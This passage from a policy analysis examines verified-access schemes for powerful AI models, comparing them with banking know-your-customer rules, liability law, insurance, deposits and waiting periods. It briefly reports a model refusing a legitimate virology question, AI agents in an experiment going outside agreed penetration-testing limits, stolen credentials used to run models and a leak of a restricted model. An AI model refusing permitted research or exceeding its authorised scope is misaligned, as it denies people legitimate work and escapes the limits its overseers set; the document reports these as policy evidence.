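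Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program leaves its biology safeguards in place at every tier, so a trusted penetration tester gets no extra help with viruses.

### Know-your-customer rules in banking

Wybitul suggests borrowing from the *know-your-customer* rules that banks follow. A bank has to establish who a customer is and what the account is for, monitor the transactions and report suspicious ones. The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force, a body set up by governments.

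These rules have recovered very little criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent of the proceeds of crime that passed through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 percent. The rules may still deter some criminals and make laundering slower and more expensive for others. Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can easily count crimes that did not happen, and verified access to AI has the same problem.

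Compliance is uneven too. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and about a fifth asked for none. Mentioning the international standards in the email did not make the firms more careful, so a written standard seems to achieve little unless somebody enforces it. Bank regulators can impose large fines for poor checks, whereas the AI programmes rely mainly on contracts that the AI companies wrote.

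LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and so has an interest in the subject, estimated that financial crime compliance cost about $206 billion worldwide in 2023. Identity checks can also keep poor people from opening bank accounts. In a 2017 World Bank survey, about a fifth of adults without an account said they lacked the necessary documents.

AI companies can check each person who applies to use a model that writes exploits more thoroughly than banks can check each customer, because few people need such a model and almost everybody needs a bank account. But misuse can be harder for AI companies to catch, because an attacker may need dangerous help only once. A money launderer usually has to keep moving money, which gives the bank many chances to notice.

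### Models that anyone can download

Verified access doesn't restrict open-weight models, because people can run them without proving their identity. Schneier, writing on Schneier on Security, dismisses a related safeguard, in which AI companies' models report malicious requests, because it "could buy us a few months at best". The same reasoning applies to identity checks. He also thinks that small open models, especially in groups, are already as good as the leading companies' models, in which case the checks would gain no time. But he gives no measurements, and the best open-weight models still appear to be some months behind.

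A lead of a few months could be valuable in cybersecurity. If open-weight models stay six months behind, verified defenders can search their software for flaws with each new model half a year before most attackers have anything as good. That helps only if someone repairs the flaws in time, and the curl team's experience suggests that fixing them takes longer than finding them.

Delay protects people less well against biological weapons, because software updates can't stop a new virus and a vaccine usually takes longer than six months to develop and distribute. Many specialised biology models are also already open. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of leading AI biology tools in which 61.5 percent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. An identity check at OpenAI cannot affect those tools, so screening DNA orders remains necessary.

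### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

An identity check offers little protection if someone other than the verified person is using the account. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google and its security company Mandiant found criminals using stolen credentials to run AI models at companies' expense, sometimes adding more than $100,000 to a bill in a day.

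Restricted models have also leaked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that a handful of outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. They apparently did not use it for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, so somebody was bound to leak it.

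Both AI companies have responded with stricter account security. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lasting access keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026, and will require sign-in methods that a fake login page cannot capture. Its limits on the number of users also help. If each person's access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching an outsider in a year, an organisation with 25 users has about a 2.5 percent chance of a leak that year. Across 200 such organisations, with 5,000 users in total, the chance of at least one leak is more than 99 percent. The limits make a leak easier to trace, but they can't keep a large programme free of leaks.

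Dishonest insiders can bypass verification and monitoring without stealing anything, and Chan and colleagues warn that this makes safeguards on the model less effective. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, he was a dishonest insider who would have passed any check of his employer and his field. The Chinese student who applied for security jobs while taking part in break-ins might also have looked suitable.

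Verification still gives insiders a reason to hesitate, because the logs connect what they do to their real names and they could lose their jobs as well as their access. This should deter a penetration tester tempted to sell a client's secrets, but it will have little effect on somebody who expects to die in an attack.

### Researchers without an institution

Institutional checks shut out people whose institutions are poor, badly organised or not OpenAI customers. In the OpenAI forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan complains of paying for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one. The model refused a question about whether the acidity inside a cell changes during a viral infection. Another user fears that the restrictions will widen the gap between well-funded laboratories and those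 in countries such as Brazil, where equipment and materials are already harder to get.

A forum thread attracts people with complaints, so it cannot show how common such refusals are. But OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Rosalind's special plan for academic laboratories is limited to American universities, although eligible organisations elsewhere have been able to apply for ordinary access since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

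Cybersecurity is more open to independent researchers, who can apply for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. However, Daybreak is not available in every region, and individuals cannot apply for the tiers that allow offensive work.

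A doctoral student in the forum thread proposes verifying individual biologists yearly through a background check, university records, published papers and a questionnaire. This would help the virologist in Taiwan, who could presumably show papers and a university ID. OpenAI has a reason to prefer organisations, because a university can supervise its laboratories and investigate a complaint, while an individual applicant may work unsupervised. A compromise would let individuals unlock ordinary virology and reserve the most dangerous subjects for supervised teams.

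### Passports and stored conversations

Applicants must submit identity documents, and the stored records of their work may be even more sensitive. A penetration tester's requests could reveal flaws that a client has not yet fixed, so anyone who stole the records would have a list of targets. Biologists may have similar worries about unpublished results.

Without records, however, an AI company would struggle to tell whether a verified user had turned to crime. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which should reduce the damage from a breach at Anthropic. Specialist firms can also verify identities, as Wybitul suggests and as already happens in part at OpenAI. This keeps some documents away from the AI company but gives another company a valuable collection of passport copies.

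People who use AI for ordinary purposes can keep all of this privacy as long as the restricted categories stay narrow. If the filters also block questions about the acidity of cells, many more people will have to identify themselves or go without an answer.

### Companies as licensing bodies

Verified access gives AI companies some of the power of a licensing board. Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because access to the strongest models can now decide which security firms succeed. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. AI companies also profit from verified access, since it lets them sell capabilities that would be too risky to offer to everyone. A company might therefore be slow to expel a large customer or might turn down a competitor.

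OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain the checks behind the decision, whereas a doctor who faces the loss of a licence can usually expect a reason and a hearing. After a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access and invited them to reapply, with no guarantee of success. One user wrote in a forum thread called *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that their access had disappeared without explanation a day after it was granted.

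Published criteria partly limit this power. Anthropic lists the evidence it accepts for each tier, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. The American government also takes part in reviewing Specialized Access, which adds an outside judgement but may not reassure a foreign electricity company that wants to test its own grid.

In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind, though it did not say that the body would decide who gets access. Such a body could issue one credential that every AI company accepted. Applicants would submit their documents once and could appeal to someone who was not selling the model. However, one mistaken approval would unlock every company's models.

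## Which substitute replaces which function

Verified access gives users of powerful AI models something to lose and creates a record of their requests, but it does not make them sober or patient or teach them professional ethics. A skill barrier could perform up to seven functions at once, while most of its substitutes perform one or two.

| Function | Where it mattered most | What replaced it | What remains unreplaced |
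|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by effort | Fake sexual images, open-source patches | Bans on nudify tools, introductions to maintainers, certificates for some AI tiers | Delay for an impulsive person who already has a working tool |
| Instilling of norms | Medicine, model aircraft clubs, penetration testing | Online safety tests, school lessons, programmes for young hackers | Years spent among practitioners |
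| Observation by others | Flight schools, model aircraft clubs, laboratories | Remote ID, screening of DNA orders, AI companies' logs | Any view of people who run open-weight models at home |
| Something to lose | Medicine, law, professional flying | Revocable fleet permits, drone certificates and AI access | A threat that works on teenagers, anonymous attackers or people who expect to die |
| Fitness in the moment | Flying model aircraft by hand, writing malicious code | Robotaxis, which make the passenger's fitness irrelevant | Any check on a drunk or furious person who gives an agent a goal |
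| Need for helpers | Prescriptions, lawsuits, large computer attacks | Refusals by AI models, short lists of permitted drugs, court orders that restrict filing | A refusal from a model that someone has stripped of its guardrails |
| Failure of attempts | Computer break-ins, biological weapons | Software updates, a second login step, DNA screening | Protection for neglected systems, and against attackers who can retry unnoticed |

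Observation has the most substitutes, because computers make it easy to keep records. But a flight instructor sat beside a student for hours and could notice any odd behaviour, while a company that sells DNA sees only an order and some paperwork. Norms have the weakest substitutes, though this may matter less than it seems, since there is little evidence that norms were what restrained trained people.

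Fitness in the moment has both the best result in the table, with robotaxis, and one of the worst, with hacking agents.

### Who chooses the goal

Robotaxis make the public safer and hacking agents put it at risk because they leave different decisions to the user. How much the AI helps does not explain the difference, since users delegate the task to it in both cases.

A robotaxi's operator takes over the risky choices, such as speed and braking, so the passenger's fitness to drive no longer matters to other road users. The user of a hacking agent still chooses the victim and decides what to do with the stolen data. Because the agent supplies the skill, concentration and persistence, harm depends mainly on what the user wants, so the user's character matters more than it did when a malicious person also had to be competent.

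A rough test for other products is how much harm a user could do to somebody else by changing only the request. A patient in Utah's prescription pilot can do very little harm, because the AI cannot start a new drug or raise a dose. American drone owners can do more than they could before DJI replaced its no-fly zones with warnings. A nudify service is the opposite of a robotaxi, because the goal its maker has already chosen is itself harmful.

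Limiting what users can ask for works when somebody can list the legitimate requests. A taxi ride needs only a few options, but general computer work needs thousands, so AI companies have turned to checking the user instead.

The distinction is imperfect. A robotaxi passenger may be on the way to commit a robbery. Agents also do things their users never asked for. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, for example, most of the penetration testers who used AI went outside the agreed limits. A user's good character does not prevent this, and the maker is better able to.

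The AI company Perplexity offers a browser assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued under anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 a judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site. An American appeals court lifted that order in August, holding that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers when the assistant carried out the user's request, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

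By that reasoning, someone who types one line and lets an agent break into a company is the intruder. But the ruling also depended on how the assistant was built. It sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, so Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The court said that a more autonomous agent, or one that contacted a website directly, might make its developer responsible. Liability could therefore depend on the agent's design, even when the user and the goal are the same. The decision is preliminary and covers only anti-hacking laws, so Amazon can still argue that Perplexity broke Amazon's terms of service.

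### Punishing afterwards or screening beforehand

When users still choose the goal, the law can threaten them with penalties or check them before they act. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compares these two approaches for accidents and identifies four factors that should determine which to use.

The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who understands the risk. People who understand their own activity better than any official will choose sensible precautions if they have to pay for the harm, whereas an official might require the wrong ones. If the authority understands the danger better, rules set in advance are preferable. Liability is less effective when the person who causes the harm can't pay for it, or when a lawsuit is unlikely, for example because nobody can tell who was responsible. But it has an advantage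 in administrative costs, because courts act only after somebody has suffered harm, while inspectors must also check the harmless majority. Shavell finds that existing law broadly follows this logic, leaving ordinary accidents mostly to lawsuits and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

The ability to pay matters most for the cases here. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Suppose a $500 precaution would cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $1,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But it saves this person only $300 on average, so he skips it.

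A negligence rule, under which careful people owe nothing, does better. If he is careless, he can expect to lose 2 percent of $30,000, or $600, which is more than the $500 precaution costs, so he takes it. Somebody with $10,000 would still skip it, because his expected loss would be only $200. People who cannot pay also take up too many dangerous activities, since part of the cost falls on their victims.

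A drone owner may not know the local flight limits, but the aviation authority does, which favours setting rules in advance. Most owners could pay over time for a small hole in a wing, but not for a crashed airliner, and police may never find out who was flying. A restriction built into the drone costs very little per flight. These factors support restrictions in the product, with legal damages for minor accidents.

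When a teenager makes a fake nude of a classmate, other students often know who did it. Suing is still nearly pointless, because the lawyer would cost more than the teenager could pay. Parents have more money, but holding them liable would help only if they could see what their child does on a phone. A regulator cannot supervise every teenager, but there are far fewer makers of these tools, so it is easier to act against the tool.

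Shavell's analysis concerns people who would prefer not to cause an accident, so it needs adjusting for a lone attacker, who wants the harm and is the only one who knows that beforehand. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who cannot pay from "disappearing" defendants, who never reach court. A court could in principle make up for disappearance by raising the damages. If victims sue one time in ten, damages of ten times the harm would restore the average penalty. But that fails when the defendant cannot pay for the harm even once, and a lone attacker is likely to be both poor and hard to reach. Prison deters some people without money, but not someone who expects to die. For that person, there is little left except screening in advance, which is costly and imperfect.

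An AI company is almost the opposite case. It knows more than any regulator about what its models can do, and it can keep records of what users ask for. Victims can find it, and it can pay for ordinary harm. Liability should therefore work fairly well, except for catastrophes whose losses exceed the company's assets. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. An AI company whose model helped somebody start a pandemic would also be unable to pay, so that risk calls for rules set in advance.

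When users cannot pay damages, responsibility shifts to companies such as robotaxi operators, drone makers and DNA sellers, which have money, are easy to find and deal with thousands of users at once. But a company that pays for all the harm its users do, and receives only a small part of the benefit, will refuse too many honest customers. Those customers cannot sue for what they lose, such as a discovery a biologist would have made if her question about viruses had been answered.

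Governments can also combine liability with regulation. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), regulators know too little about each risk, while some injurers are never sued or cannot pay. Using both is generally better than using either alone, because each partly makes up for the other's weaknesses.

### Developers' liability for what users do

American courts have so far been reluctant to hold a general-purpose service liable for its users' acts. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a social network had not aided terrorist attacks merely because terrorists used it. A company must have knowingly done something wrong that substantially helped, as Wolters Kluwer's *Cox v. Sony* explains, and not merely have failed to stop its users.

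In March 2026 the Supreme Court took a similar view of copyright. An internet provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. The think tank AEI expects this to protect AI developers whose users infringe copyright on their own initiative. If courts applied the same rule outside copyright, the provider of a general image model would be fairly safe from liability, while a nudify service would clearly be tailored to harm.

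Unlike a social network or an internet provider, a chatbot composes the answer itself. According to Newsday, one of the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting accuses OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Besides money, the plaintiffs want the court to order OpenAI to keep banned users off ChatGPT and alert the police to anyone who poses a real risk of violence. If they succeeded, a lawsuit about past harm would require OpenAI to screen all ChatGPT users.

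OpenAI faces similar claims over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow who says ChatGPT helped the attacker plan the shooting replied that free speech does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, October 2026).

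Shavell's factors suggest a middle course for such cases, holding a developer liable only when it ignored a warning or left out a safeguard that competitors use. This would give the developer a reason to take care, whereas making it pay for every crime that involved its model would punish it for things it could not have foreseen. But under a negligence rule, a judge must decide what a careful AI company would have done, and there is not yet much settled practice to compare it with.

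Europe is moving further towards liability without fault. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. It covers software and AI, and victims can claim for psychological harm, according to Inside Privacy. The law firm Reed Smith says the rules apply to products put on the market after 8 December and make it easier for victims to prove their case. Companies must also disclose evidence, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which should help people who cannot see a company's logs. Victims can still claim only if the product was defective. A court might decide that guardrails that fail at the first attempt are a defect, or that the maker is not responsible for a determined criminal's misuse.

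OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits over catastrophes. A company would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was weak and unlikely to pass. The legislature did pass a different bill that requires large developers to have independent audits (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). Shavell's analysis supports audits for disasters too large for a company to pay for. It gives much less support to the liability shield, because a careless company can also publish reports.

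### Insurance, and insurers' retreat

When people cannot pay for the harm they might cause, governments can make them buy insurance, as most already do with drivers. Few such people would buy it voluntarily. Shavell calculates that if the person with $30,000 insured against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that the victim would otherwise bear.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance makes people more careful when insurers can observe their precautions. When insurers cannot, it makes people less careful, because the insurer pays whether or not they took precautions. The insurance requirement can also wrongly shut out people with little money whose activity is worth the risk.

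Insurance suits drones fairly well, because an insurer could read the flight records and charge reckless owners more. It would work badly for open-weight models run at home, because insurers can't see how they are used. Liability policies also usually exclude harm that the customer meant to cause, so insurance addresses carelessness but does little about malice.

Insurers have started to exclude AI losses from business policies. Until recently, these policies often covered such losses because they did not mention AI. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policies introduced optional wording that excludes injury and damage arising from generative AI, according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). By April, large insurers including Chubb, Travelers and AIG had filed to use that wording or their own version. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of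 CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 such exclusions in force across 49 states by the middle of the year.

Lyons explains that insurers fear thousands of identical claims at once. An AI system that inspects products, for example, could pass a whole faulty batch before anybody noticed. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss in a given year. The average cost is $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will hardly ever face more than 20 claims. If all the customers use the same model and one fault causes all the losses, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. Insurers also have very little history to help them estimate how likely that year is.

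A government that made AI insurance compulsory now might find that few companies would sell it. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026) reported in August that the ordinary state-regulated market offered no replacement for the AI cover that insurers had excluded. According to Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026), many policies still do not mention AI, which leaves customers and insurers to argue about coverage after a loss. The exclusions could still do some good by giving companies that have to bear their own losses a stronger reason to check what their AI does, if they have enough money to cover those losses.

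### Deposits and waiting periods

A deposit works even against people who could not pay a penalty afterward, because someone else already holds the money, but it must be large enough to deter misuse. If a criminal expects to gain $1,000 by misusing a restricted AI model, and the company would notice one time in five, the deposit must exceed $5,000 to make the crime unprofitable. If the company also wrongly confiscates the deposits of 1 percent of honest users, honest users lose an average of $50 each, and those who cannot spare $5,000 never get access. The $10 charge suggested for curl's bug reports avoids excluding people in this way because the stakes are much smaller.

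Deposits deter people who are after money. They would do almost nothing to deter an attacker motivated by hatred, and a thief could pay the deposit with someone else's card.

Waiting periods imitate selection by effort without requiring skill, and some evidence from gun sales suggests they work. In 2017 Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared American states before and after changes in the law, and estimated that making handgun buyers wait a few days cut gun homicides by about 17 percent. Other changes in those states may explain part of the fall. A gun, like an AI agent, takes little training to use, so a delay that deters impulsive gun buyers might also deter impulsive users of an agent.

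An AI company could, for example, wait three days before switching on a new account's offensive security features. The delay would barely inconvenience an honest penetration tester, but it would be a serious problem for an organisation already under attack, so defenders would have to enrol before they needed help. Patient attackers could also open accounts early, so the delay would stop a teenager with a grudge more often than an organised group.

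### How many innocent people a check catches

Screening people in advance always flags some innocent ones, and dangerous people are so rare that the innocent people flagged can vastly outnumber them. Suppose one user in 100,000 is dangerous, and a check catches 90 percent of dangerous users and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Among 10 million users, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 100,000 innocent ones, or about 1,100 for each dangerous user caught.

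Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged person. If each innocent person loses $10 of time answering a question, catching one bad user costs innocent users about $11,000, which would be cheap for preventing a serious attack. If each loses $5,000 because they cannot work, the cost is more than $5 million. A flag should therefore lead to another check before anybody loses access or gets a visit from the police. A second, equally accurate check that made its mistakes independently would leave about 1,000 innocent people and 81 bad users flagged, or 12 to one, but it would also let another nine bad users through.

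Checking a smaller group helps even more if attackers are more common in it. If one in 1,000 people who order a certain kind of DNA is an attacker, the same check flags about 11 innocent people for each attacker. Few harmless people ever need to buy such material, while hundreds of millions use a chatbot. An equally accurate check is therefore much fairer at the point of sale than on every conversation. It works only as long as attackers still have to go through that sale. If they are no more common among buyers than among everyone else, the ratio goes back to 1,100 innocent people for each attacker.
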